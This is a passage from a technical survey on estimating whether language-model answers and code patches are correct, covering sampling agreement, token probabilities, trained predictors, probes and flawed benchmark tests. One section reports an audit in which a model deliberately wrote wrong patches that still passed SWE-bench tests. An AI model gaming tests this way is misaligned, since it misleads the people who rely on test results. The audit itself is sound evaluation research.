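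**Symbolic execution** looks for such an input by analyzing the code. It replaces the age with an unknown *x*, follows each path through both programs, and records the condition for counting the passenger, which is *x* > 60 in one and *x* ≥ 60 in the other. A solver then searches for a value of *x* that satisfies only one of the conditions, and finds 60. Sharma and David allowed ten seconds per pair and treated programs as equivalent if the solver found no difference in that time. On easy problems, this grouping changed the correlation between entropy and tests passed from −0.04 to −0.56.

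Wei and colleagues compared running programs, symbolic execution, CodeBLEU, text embeddings and a language-inference model as ways to group samples on LiveCodeBench. Running the programs gave the strongest correlation with correctness for all four models tested, and symbolic execution was generally much weaker. Its solver often ran out of time on complicated programs, which then counted as equivalent by default, so low entropy could simply mean that the code was hard to analyse. The solver also tried impossible inputs, such as arrays of negative length, unless someone had specified which inputs were valid.

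| Method | What it approximates | Typical mistake | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads both programs | A programmer's opinion on equivalence | Separates equivalent programs, and sometimes merges different ones | A capable model, but no execution |
| Run both on shared inputs | Equal outputs on a sample of inputs | Merges programs that differ on an untested input | A safe environment, all dependencies and varied inputs |
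| Symbolic execution | Equal outputs on all paths explored in the time limit | Merges programs too complicated to analyse | A tool for the language and a statement of valid inputs |

Running the programs is better when they are quick, repeatable and safe to run and when someone can generate varied inputs, as with most single functions. Bouchard and colleagues recommend it over their own method when good tests and a reliable environment are available. A judge is more practical when the code needs a private database or missing libraries, or when running it could delete files or send messages. Bouchard and colleagues also suggest having the judge propose groups and using a few generated tests to settle the doubtful pairs, but they have not tested this. It is unclear how much less accurate a judge is than execution, because Wei and colleagues did not include a judge in their comparison and the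 two studies used different models and measures.

### Samples that share a bug

Better grouping does not help when a model writes the same wrong program every time. Wei and colleagues measured how often this happens on the easy LiveCodeBench problems, with six programs per problem from each of two small models. Among problems where at least three of the six programs were wrong, five or six shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of cases for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. The figure was 6% when three of the six programs came from each model, because a group of five would then need both models to make the same mistake.

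Mixing models also made the entropy a better estimator of correctness. With twelve programs per problem, its correlation with correctness was −0.67 for Qwen3-8B alone and −0.74 for a mix of Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B. The gain was smaller when both models came from the same family. For example, mixing Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-8B changed the correlation from −0.69 to −0.70, and mixing gpt-oss-120B with a smaller model from its family gave no improvement.

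The difference is larger when few false acceptances are tolerable. With a threshold that accepted 5% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, grouping by language inference accepted 5% of the right ones, the same as chance. Grouping by execution accepted 40%, and adding GLM4-9B raised that to 72%. For builders who can run a second model, one from a different family is the better choice.

### Passing the tests and being correct

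All of these results use tests as the grader, and passing shows only that a program works on the inputs the test writer chose. According to *Checking the Checkers*, expanding the tests for HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, 80-fold lowered models' pass rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. On MBPP, the set of basic problems from which Bouchard and colleagues' Java problems were translated, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's samples that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of such samples were wrong, so the extended tests caught more wrong programs but also rejected some correct ones.

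The problem is greater for changes to real software. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for such work, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives the project's code and a bug report or feature request, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The tests come from the project's own fix. Some fail before the fix and pass after it, and others check that existing functions still work. However, as *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly* (2025) points out, the benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed, so a patch can break something else and still pass.

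*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extended these tests and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, all from the 30 highest-ranked systems. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first to fifth place.

Yu and colleagues distinguish coverage gaps, where the original tests never run part of the changed code, from semantic blind spots, where the tests run the code but do not check the behaviour that matters. For example, one task from the web framework Django involves passing a database password through a setting that accepts only strings. The original test uses a password that is already a string, so it accepted 25 patches that fail on a numeric password. Such a bug can make both the confidence estimate and the grade wrong. If most of a model's samples omit the conversion to a string, their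 agreement produces high confidence, and passing the test makes that confidence appear justified.

Language models wrote the added tests, so some of the 2,184 rejections may be mistakes, as about half of the rejections on MBPP were. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes by requiring the project's own fix to pass every new test and by loosening tests that depended on how that fix was written.

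Tests are even weaker against patches written to fool them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write deliberately wrong patches for 49 sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. On 11 of them (22.4%), at least one wrong patch passed the tests. When a stronger model wrote the patches, the rate was 57.8%. *Checking the Checkers* cites 28.5%, from an earlier version of Rajan's paper. The revised version checks that each passing patch behaves differently from the correct fix. Without that check, the 22.4% would have been 28.6%.

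### Tests that reject right answers

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task description did not request.

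The audit covered only tasks that models found hard, which are more likely to have flawed tests, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is 82, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks have serious flaws. The research organisation Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. All the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. A model that has memorized a fix will write it in every sample, so its programs agree with each other and pass the tests. This would make an estimator based on agreement look more accurate than it would be on new code.

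The replacement had similar problems. OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that accept incomplete fixes. Another audit found that overly strict tests were even more common in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. In that audit, described in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026), two AI models examined 2,265 tasks and wrote alternative fixes to check suspected problems. They judged that the tests for 1,091 tasks (48%) reject a correct fix, and both models confirmed 963 of these.

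Incorrect patches can therefore pass the tests, and correct ones can fail them, even within one benchmark. Anyone who uses test results as labels to evaluate an estimator should have engineers read samples of both the passing and the failing patches, because each sample can reveal only one of these errors.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

A patch can also do what the task requires and still be unacceptable to the software's maintainers, for instance because it duplicates existing code or ignores the project's conventions. The evaluation organisation METR asked maintainers to review patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, written by agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after a correction for inconsistency in their decisions. METR does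 not present this result as a limit on what the agents can do, because the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

The company Cognition built a benchmark, FrontierCode, that grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June as a measure of code quality as well as correctness. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent works alone on a real issue from an open-source project, and its patch must pass hidden tests and satisfy a marking guide written by a maintainer. The guide covers behaviour, damage to existing functions, style and the project's conventions. In October 2026 Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, which uses the same merge criterion.

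Passing the tests, being correct and being fit to merge are different outcomes, so an estimator calibrated for one may be badly miscalibrated for another. If half of the patches that pass would not be merged, a patch with a well-calibrated 0.9 chance of passing might have only a 0.45 chance of being merged. Functional entropy cannot correct for this difference because it is designed to compare only the behaviour of patches. It groups a tidy patch with a messy one that does the same thing, and each raises the other's score.

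### Multi-file and agentic work

The evidence for functional entropy comes from short, self-contained programs. Bouchard and colleagues did not test multi-file projects or agents that run and revise code, and they warn that errors in agentic work may carry over from one step to the next. All five of their models were commercial, and newer ones have since overtaken them. Wei and colleagues also used contest problems, and excluded tasks with more than one acceptable behaviour. Many feature requests have more than one, since two good patches may word an error message differently or handle an unmentioned case differently.

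These methods are also harder to apply to an agent's patches in practice. The input to a patched project may include files, a database and a sequence of user actions, which are more difficult to generate than a list of numbers. A judge would have to read the surrounding code to tell whether two patches are equivalent. Producing ten samples also means running the agent ten more times.

The nearest evidence comes from choosing among several patches. *R2E-Gym* (2025) sampled many attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task and scored them in two ways, by running generated tests and by having a trained model read the patch and the agent's steps. Both methods picked better patches as the number of attempts grew. But the generated tests often gave several patches the same score, and a few tests passed wrong patches while failing right ones. The trained model's scores could be influenced by superficial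 cues. These results do not show whether any of the scores is a reliable probability that the chosen patch is correct.

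## Scoring a single answer: token probabilities, self-evaluation and trained predictors

Scoring a single answer avoids the extra computation of generating several. It also doesn't require testing whether answers are equivalent, so the same method can score prose, programs and proofs. The score can come from the probabilities the model computed while generating the answer, from the model's own evaluation of the finished answer, or from a separate predictor trained on graded answers.

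### Token probabilities

Multiplying an answer's token probabilities penalises length, so the usual length-normalised score takes their geometric mean instead. For an answer with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ to a question *q*, it is

$$\bar{p} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(t_i \mid q, t_{<i})\right)$$

where *t*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before *t*ᵢ. This score assumes that every token is equally informative, although most tokens in a sentence are routine and only a few carry the facts. The minimum token probability assumes instead that an answer is only as reliable as its least likely token:

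$$p_{\min} = \min_{i} P(t_i \mid q, t_{<i})$$

Suppose a model writes "The bridge opened in 1932" as five tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.40, so the year is the least certain token. The geometric mean is 0.78 and the minimum is 0.40. If the model adds twenty tokens of routine detail at 0.95 each, the mean rises to 0.91 and the minimum stays at 0.40, although the year is as doubtful as before. But if the 0.40 belonged to "The", because the sentence could just as well have begun with "It", the minimum would be equally low even if the model were sure of the date.

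Correcting for length does not always help. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, tested five open models on three sets of factual questions with free-form answers. The mean log-probability, which ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean, had an average AUROC of 0.646. The uncorrected sum of the log-probabilities reached 0.715, close to the 0.739 of their own method, which uses the probabilities of up to ten sampled answers. But the grading method may have raised the sum's score. An answer counted as right if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer, and extra words lower both that overlap and the sum.

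These scores use only the probability of the token the model actually wrote. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, use the probabilities of all *V* tokens in the model's vocabulary at every step:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln\big(V \cdot P(j \mid q, t_{<i})\big)$$

The score is 0 if the model gives every token the same probability, and it rises as the distribution becomes less uniform. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.27, while 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 give 0.43, even though the top token is likelier. Self-certainty therefore depends heavily on how close to zero the other tokens' probabilities are, and it can be fairly high when the model splits most of the probability between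 two tokens. Using it as an estimator assumes that models give the alternatives lower probabilities when they are right.

Kang and colleagues used self-certainty to pick one of several answers. They compared it with universal self-consistency and with a single program written without randomness on LiveCodeBench's programming problems, where final answers don't repeat and so can't be counted in a vote. Self-certainty beat the single program for both Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, and its accuracy improved as the number of samples grew. Universal self-consistency did worse than the single program for Llama, but for Qwen it fell between the single program and self-certainty. A perfect selector would have done much better for Llama, whose samples often included a correct program that self-certainty failed to pick.

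Voting still works better when answers can be counted. With 64 samples per MATH problem, selecting answers by self-certainty raised Llama's accuracy from 49.1% to 56.7%, but ordinary voting raised it to 63.4%. Giving more confident answers more votes raised it to 64.1%.

In these tests, self-certainty also avoided two faults of the mean log-probability, which tended to be higher for longer responses and gave higher scores to responses that repeated themselves or rambled without reaching an answer. But self-certainty is not a probability, so a user would need graded answers to interpret its scores. On a word problem about the price of 16 glasses, for example, a right answer scored 17.81 and a wrong one 17.13. Like agreement between samples, token scores also miss mistakes that a model makes consistently.

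### Asking the model for a verdict

Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) is also a token probability, but it belongs to the model's true-or-false verdict on its finished answer. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, gives a detailed recipe. Because a vocabulary can contain several versions of each word, such as "True" with and without a leading space, the program adds up the versions and divides:

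$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{\sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}} P(v)}{\sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}} P(v) + \sum_{v \in \mathcal{F}} P(v)}$$

Here 𝒯 and ℱ are the sets of tokens that mean true and false. If two versions of "True" have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and the versions of "False" have a total probability of 0.20, the score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

To get a model's stated confidence, the user asks it for a number, such as the percentage chance that its answer is right. This works with any commercial service because it needs only text. But the model writes this number as part of its output, and the number is not guaranteed to reflect the model's internal probabilities.

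Phalod tested whether P(True) adds anything to token probabilities. Five open models of up to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Each model picked the option with the highest mean log-probability and then judged its own pick. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886, against 0.555 for a confidence score based on the mean log-probability and 0.753 for one based on the sum. On TruthfulQA, the sum-based score did better than P(True), at 0.742 against 0.667. The comparison with the sum is inexact because that score was tested on the options with the highest summed log-probability, rather than the highest mean.

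Smaller or differently trained models did worse. TinyLlama's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so its wrong answers tended to score higher than its right ones. Rewording the prompt that asks whether an answer is correct raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on the same test from 0.548 to 0.620. P(True) was sometimes worse calibrated than the mean log-probability, even where it ranked answers better.

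The study's design may also have made some mistakes easy to catch. Qwen-7B answered only 60% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly when it had to choose by mean log-probability. Some of its wrong picks may have been options it would have rejected if asked directly, and a verdict exposes those more easily than errors it would repeat when asked.

Phalod warns that the results may not extend to free-form answers. In the study, the program scored a few given options instead of having a model write an answer, and the answer key determined exactly whether each pick was right. Free-form answers can rarely be graded that exactly.

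Results on written-out answers support the warning. Xiao and colleagues had models write paragraph-length answers to questions from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Llama3-70B's P(True) for its own answers had an AUROC of only 0.584 and a calibration error of 0.20. P(True) did much better on the SQL and Python problems that Bouchard and colleagues tested, so it has to be checked on each kind of task.

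Stated confidence performs similarly. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked six open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100. The AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.78 on TriviaQA and from 0.50 to 0.63 on MMLU, and every model was overconfident on both.

### Training the model to state useful confidence

Models are overconfident partly because reinforcement learning usually rewards right answers and ignores the confidence stated with them. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* reports that after such training, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence on HotpotQA questions averaged 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong.

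The researchers changed the reward so that it depends on the order of the confidence scores. They pool 1,536 answers, 32 to each of 48 questions, and sort them by stated confidence. Right answers earn a reward and wrong ones an equal penalty, and the size depends on the answer's rank *r*, counted up from the least confident of *n* answers:

$$\alpha_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{1}{n-j+1}$$

With five answers, the weight is 1/5 = 0.20 for the least confident answer and 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.28 for the most confident. A mistake on the most confident answer therefore counts more than eleven times as much as one on the least confident, which rewards high confidence only where the model is likely to be right.

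After this training, the average stated confidence was 0.89 for right answers and 0.52 for wrong ones. A rival method, which penalises the squared gap between confidence and correctness, gave averages of 0.45 and 0.39. These averages cover only questions that all the trained versions got right or all got wrong, so that differences in accuracy do not affect them.

Among the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, 66.0% were right after the ranking-based training, 53.5% after the calibration-based training and 45.5% after training on correctness alone. On six datasets the model had not trained on, the ranking-based version was still ahead of the untrained model, at 62.0% to 59.1%. But its calibration error on the original task was 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the rival method, so its scores need recalibrating before anyone reads them as probabilities.

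The method also requires a program that can grade every answer during training, so open-ended writing and extended conversations are outside its scope. The advantage did carry over to basic Python tasks.

### Learning from a record of past answers

Xiao and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether an answer is right, instead of asking a model about its own answer. Each training record contains a question, a response, the name of the model that wrote it and a correctness label from a judge that had seen the reference answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 records for each answering model. The score is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to "yes" when asked whether the response is right.

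Some predictors were trained on only one model's answers. The main version, called a Generalized Correctness Model, was trained on answers from eight models. The table compares these predictors with an untrained P(True) on MMLU and on Spider, a test of turning English questions into SQL queries. Each cell gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets.

| Estimator | Llama3.1-8B on MMLU | Gemma3-27B on MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B on Spider | Llama3.1-8B on Spider |
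|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), no training | 0.807 (0.219) | 0.707 (0.197) | 0.810 (0.339) | 0.891 (0.352) |
| Trained on that model's answers | 0.857 (0.017) | 0.811 (0.037) | 0.838 (0.031) | 0.901 (0.028) |
| Trained on several models' answers | 0.890 (0.023) | 0.865 (0.029) | 0.891 (0.033) | 0.929 (0.023) |

On MMLU, the general predictor beat the eight specialised ones by an average of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC. It had as many training records as all eight combined, so part of its advantage may come from the extra data. But it also worked on models whose answers were not in its training data. For Phi-3-mini, it reached an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini itself. For Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model four times the general predictor's size, the two kinds of predictor did equally well.

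To find out what the predictors use, Xiao and colleagues withheld parts of the record. A predictor given only the question can learn which kinds of question models get wrong. Adding the model's chosen option letter lets the predictor use its own knowledge of the subject, and this raised accuracy by 7 percentage points for the general predictor and 4 for the specialised one. Adding the full response helped again, so the wording contains information beyond the answer. For example, "I believe the answer is 4" may suggest more doubt than "4".

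The gain from wording is also the one most likely to disappear. If a developer retrains a model to sound more certain, the predictor may rate its answers as more likely to be correct because of the new tone. The model's name mattered less than the wording. Removing it lowered the accuracy of the version given the question and the chosen letter by 2.6 points, but AUROC only fell from 0.852 to 0.847.

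For those who cannot train a predictor, Xiao and colleagues tried retrieving the five most similar past questions, with their answers and labels, and adding them to the prompt. This raised the AUROC of Qwen3-32B's stated confidence in Gemma's answers from 0.725 to 0.796, but did not help Qwen3-8B. Retrieval also took about 2.6 seconds per answer, compared with about an eighth of a second for the trained predictor.

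### Does a model know more about its own answers than another model does?

Self-evaluation is most appealing if a model has information about its own correctness that other models lack. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own correctness and each other's. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

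Those two percentages are weak evidence, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly and a predictor that always predicted "right" would be about as accurate. The AUROC figures are more informative. For Llama's answers, Llama had an AUROC of 0.747 and Qwen 0.753. For Qwen's answers, Qwen had 0.763 and Llama 0.732. On average, self-prediction was slightly better, at 0.755 against 0.743. That difference is too small to establish private information, but the test does not rule out a modest amount of it.

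When the predictors also saw the responses, a model's ability in the subject mattered more than whether it had written the response. Llama judged its own responses with 80.7% accuracy, but Qwen judged them with 84.4%. Qwen does better on MMLU, so it can recognise more of Llama's mistakes. The same pattern appeared among five smaller models that were given no training for the task. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, and it judged Mistral-7B's (AUROC 0.844) better than its own (0.794).

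Studies of models' internal activations seem to point the other way. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer, and a probe is a small classifier trained to read something from them. Liu and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the first token of each answer, before the model had written the rest. Depending on the model and dataset, the probes predicted correctness with 67% to 80% accuracy, compared with 54% to 74% for always guessing the more common outcome. Probes that used the token probabilities implied by each layer often ranked answers better, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.94.

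Activations therefore contain information about correctness that was often missing from the numbers the same models gave when prompted. Some of that information may concern the question, such as its difficulty, and could also be present in the activations of any other model given the same question. Liu and colleagues did not compare their probes with probes on another model's activations, so their results do not show that the information is available only from the answering model.

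Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made that comparison for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their probes predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations produced by the question alone. Some probes used that model's own activations, and others used a different model's. Over the full test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues' results.

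Ashuach and colleagues then argued that such a test can miss private information. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Suppose each model's activations contain private information about whether it remembers a fact. A probe on Qwen's activations would learn whether Qwen remembers it, and because Llama usually remembers the same facts, the probe would also predict Llama's success well. It would score about as well as a probe on Llama's own activations, despite each model's private information.

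They therefore repeated the test, without retraining the probes, on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. There was no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the deeper layers, and the researchers consider this consistent with each model retrieving facts from its own memory.

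The size of this advantage depends partly on how the questions were selected. When the models disagree, whatever a probe has learned about the other model's success pushes its predictions in the wrong direction. All the probes also did much worse on these questions than on the full sets. In practice, nobody can pick out such questions without already knowing which model is right.

The two studies are compatible. Xiao and colleagues show that on an ordinary mix of exam questions, a builder loses little or nothing by having another model predict correctness, and gains if that model has more knowledge. This result does not rule out private information, and Ashuach and colleagues show that activations contain some about whether a model will recall a fact. They do not show that the model can report this information when prompted, or that it helps in judging an answer already written. The largest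 model they tested had 32 billion parameters, so the findings may not hold for the leading commercial models.

Other evidence suggests that most of the useful signal is available to models other than the one that wrote the answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained on one model's text also detected made-up content in other models' text, with AUROCs typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for the original model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) likewise detects hallucinations from the activations of a separate observer model, so it can be used with commercial models whose internals are closed. It doesn't test a probe on the writing model's own activations, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using an observer.

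*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its later behaviour better than explanations written by other models. This advantage for self-knowledge is about predicting a model's behaviour rather than the correctness of its answers, so it does not bear directly on correctness estimation.

### Moving a trained predictor to new questions

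A trained predictor is useful only if it works on questions unlike those in its training records. When Xiao and colleagues applied the general predictor trained on MMLU to TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896 compared with 0.895. But its calibration error was higher, at 0.105 compared with 0.023.

Recalibration fixed most of this. Fitting a curve from scores to observed accuracy on 5% of the TriviaQA records, roughly 700 graded answers, reduced the error to 0.031. This worked because the scores already ranked the answers well. Both datasets mostly test factual knowledge, so this result does not show that a predictor would transfer from trivia to, say, proofs.

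Many probes fail to transfer when tested over a wider range of tasks. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes on seven datasets and tested each probe on all seven. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction in activation space. Probes trained on any of three sets of factual questions worked on the other two. Probes trained on biology or mathematics mostly did not work on other datasets.

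Most pairs of probes pointed in quite different directions, and the more their directions differed, the more accuracy they tended to lose when swapped between tasks (a correlation of 0.59). A probe trained on six tasks did not work well on the seventh, but when the training mix included the target task, the probe was only slightly worse than one trained on that task alone.

Two other studies report similar failures. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), both simple probes and more elaborate detectors performed close to chance outside their training data. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) used small sets of neurons in six subject areas and found an average AUROC of 0.783 within an area but 0.563 across areas.

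The successes mostly involve similar tasks. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) transferred a probe from grade-school mathematics to olympiad problems and vice versa. In both directions, it beat every method that did not use a probe of this kind. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) trained a probe on two question-answering datasets and used it to steer models on other benchmarks. This improved their accuracy by 14% and their calibration error by 49% on average. The result shows that the probe's direction was useful for changing answers, which is not quite the same as detecting wrong ones.

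How well a probe transfers to other datasets also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Llama probe was 18.9 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, and it kept 15.2 of those points on other datasets. Probes for Gemma and Qwen lost their whole advantage there. Transfer between two tasks can work better in one direction than the other. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used probes to predict a model's verdict on its own answer. A probe trained on a language-inference task had an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, but one trained on trivia had only 0.587 on language inference.

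A builder who wants to use a trained predictor on a new kind of question should therefore first grade a few hundred answers and compute the predictor's AUROC on them. If it is still high, the builder can use the same labels to recalibrate the scores. If it is near 0.5, the predictor needs training examples from the new task.

In the table, "None to rank" means a method can order answers without labels, but you still need some graded answers to read its scores as probabilities.

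| Method | Access needed | Cost | Labels needed | Domains tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or summed log-probability | Probabilities of the written tokens | Almost nothing beyond writing the answer | None to rank | Short factual answers, multiple choice, mathematics |
| Self-certainty | Probabilities of all tokens at every step | Almost nothing beyond writing the answer | None to rank | Mathematics, code |
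| P(True) | Token probabilities for the verdict | One extra reading of the question and answer | None to rank | Multiple choice, trivia, exam answers, code |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A short extra output | None to rank | Trivia, exam answers |
| Training for selective prediction | Model weights | A reinforcement learning run, then a short extra output | An automatic grade for every training answer | Factual questions, mathematics, basic Python |
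| Generalized Correctness Model | Text of the question and answer | One fine-tuning run, then about 0.1 seconds per answer | About 10,000 per answering model, and about 700 to recalibrate on a new dataset | Exam answers, trivia, SQL |
| Activation probe | Internal activations | A small classifier, with almost no cost per answer | About 5,000 to 14,000 in Liu and colleagues' tests | Trivia, exam answers, biology, mathematics |

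## Long answers, proofs and advice scored part by part

All the methods for scoring a single answer give it one number, however long it is. Suppose an answer makes 40 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being right. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. A well-calibrated estimator would give every such answer 0.45, and that score wouldn't show where any error was. On average, 0.8 of the 40 claims is wrong, so an answer that contains any mistake usually contains one or two. A user who throws it away usually loses 38 or 39 correct claims.

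Scoring the claims separately solves that problem, but the claim scores do not determine the score for the whole answer. Suppose an answer makes 40 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right. If mistakes always occurred together, the chance that all 40 claims are right would be 98%. If no two mistakes ever occurred in the same answer, it would be 1 − 40 × 0.02, or 20%. Even if every claim score is perfectly calibrated, the chance could be anywhere between these two values.

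Researchers divide long answers into factual claims, reasoning steps or the criteria of a marking guide, known as a rubric.

| | Factual claims | Reasoning steps | Rubric criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the parts come from | A model splits the finished text into short statements | The writer numbers the steps, or a model splits the text afterwards | An expert or a model lists what a good answer should contain |
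| How to score a part | Token probabilities, resampling, or a judge with evidence | A judge checks whether the step follows from earlier ones | A judge decides whether the answer meets the criterion |
| How to recombine them | Share of claims that are right | The proof fails if a step it needs is wrong | Sum of points, compared with a pass mark |
| Errors that division adds | Claims lose their context, and an omission leaves no claim to score | Graders disagree about where an error starts, and false alarms add up | A fault that nobody listed costs nothing, and points elsewhere can offset a fatal one |

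### Factual claims

Programs usually divide prose by having a language model rewrite it as a list of statements that each make sense alone. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies into claims this way before applying semantic entropy.

How an answer is split into claims can change its score. "The bridge, a steel arch by Anna Berg, opened in 1932" contains two claims if the material and the designer count as one, and three if they are separate. If only the year is wrong, the share of correct claims is 0.50 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. Splitting can also produce a claim such as "It opened in 1932", which doesn't name the bridge and may be compared with evidence about another one. And because the program has rewritten the claims, the token probabilities of the original text no longer apply to them.

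*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids these errors by using tasks that have exactly one correct long answer. A program generates new problems for its benchmark, SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), so models cannot have memorised the answers. The main results come from six tasks.

| Task | What the model has to write | Smallest units in the reference answers |
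|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | The complementary sequence, with A swapped for T and C for G | 28,972 |
| Kronecker product | A matrix in which each entry multiplies one entry from each of two given matrices | 8,618 |
| First-order logic | The truth value of every variable that follows from given formulas | 8,410 |
| Words collection | All words of one kind in a passage, such as animals, in order | 6,000 |
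| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input | 1,934 |
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 863 |

Amit and colleagues call the smallest unit of an answer an atom, such as one entry of a matrix. A line is a larger group of atoms, such as a row. An atom counts as right only if it is identical to the one in the same position in the reference answer. No judge is involved, so the labels contain no grading mistakes. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, 68.0% of the atoms the models wrote were right on the code task, but only 37.8% were right on DNA translation, even though the translation rule is trivial.

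### Finding the errors inside one answer

Once an answer has parts, there are two ways to compute the AUROC. Pooled AUROC compares every right part with every wrong part across the whole test set. Within-answer AUROC compares only parts of the same answer. If *s*(*u*) is the score of part *u*,

$$\text{pooled} = P\big(s(u) > s(v) \mid u \text{ right},\ v \text{ wrong}\big)$$

$$\text{within-answer} = P\big(s(u) > s(v) \mid u \text{ right},\ v \text{ wrong, same answer}\big)$$

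with ties counting as half in both. Amit and colleagues call the first macro-AUROC and the second micro-AUROC.

Pooled and within-answer AUROC can differ greatly. Suppose a model writes ten claims on an easy topic, nine of them right, and ten on a hard topic, one of them right. An estimator gives every claim on the easy topic 0.9 and every claim on the hard one 0.4. Of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong claim, the estimator orders 81 correctly, all of them pairing a right claim from the easy answer with a wrong one from the hard answer. It orders one pair incorrectly and ties the other 18. Each tie counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. But the within-answer AUROC is only 0.5, because all the claims in an answer get the same score. The scores can therefore help a user decide which answer to distrust, but not which claims within it.

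Many of the models in SALT came close to this. Their within-answer AUROC for atoms was mostly between 0.45 and 0.7. Pooled AUROC was significantly higher for lines than for atoms, so the scores picked out doubtful rows better than doubtful entries. Calibration did not show the same gap.

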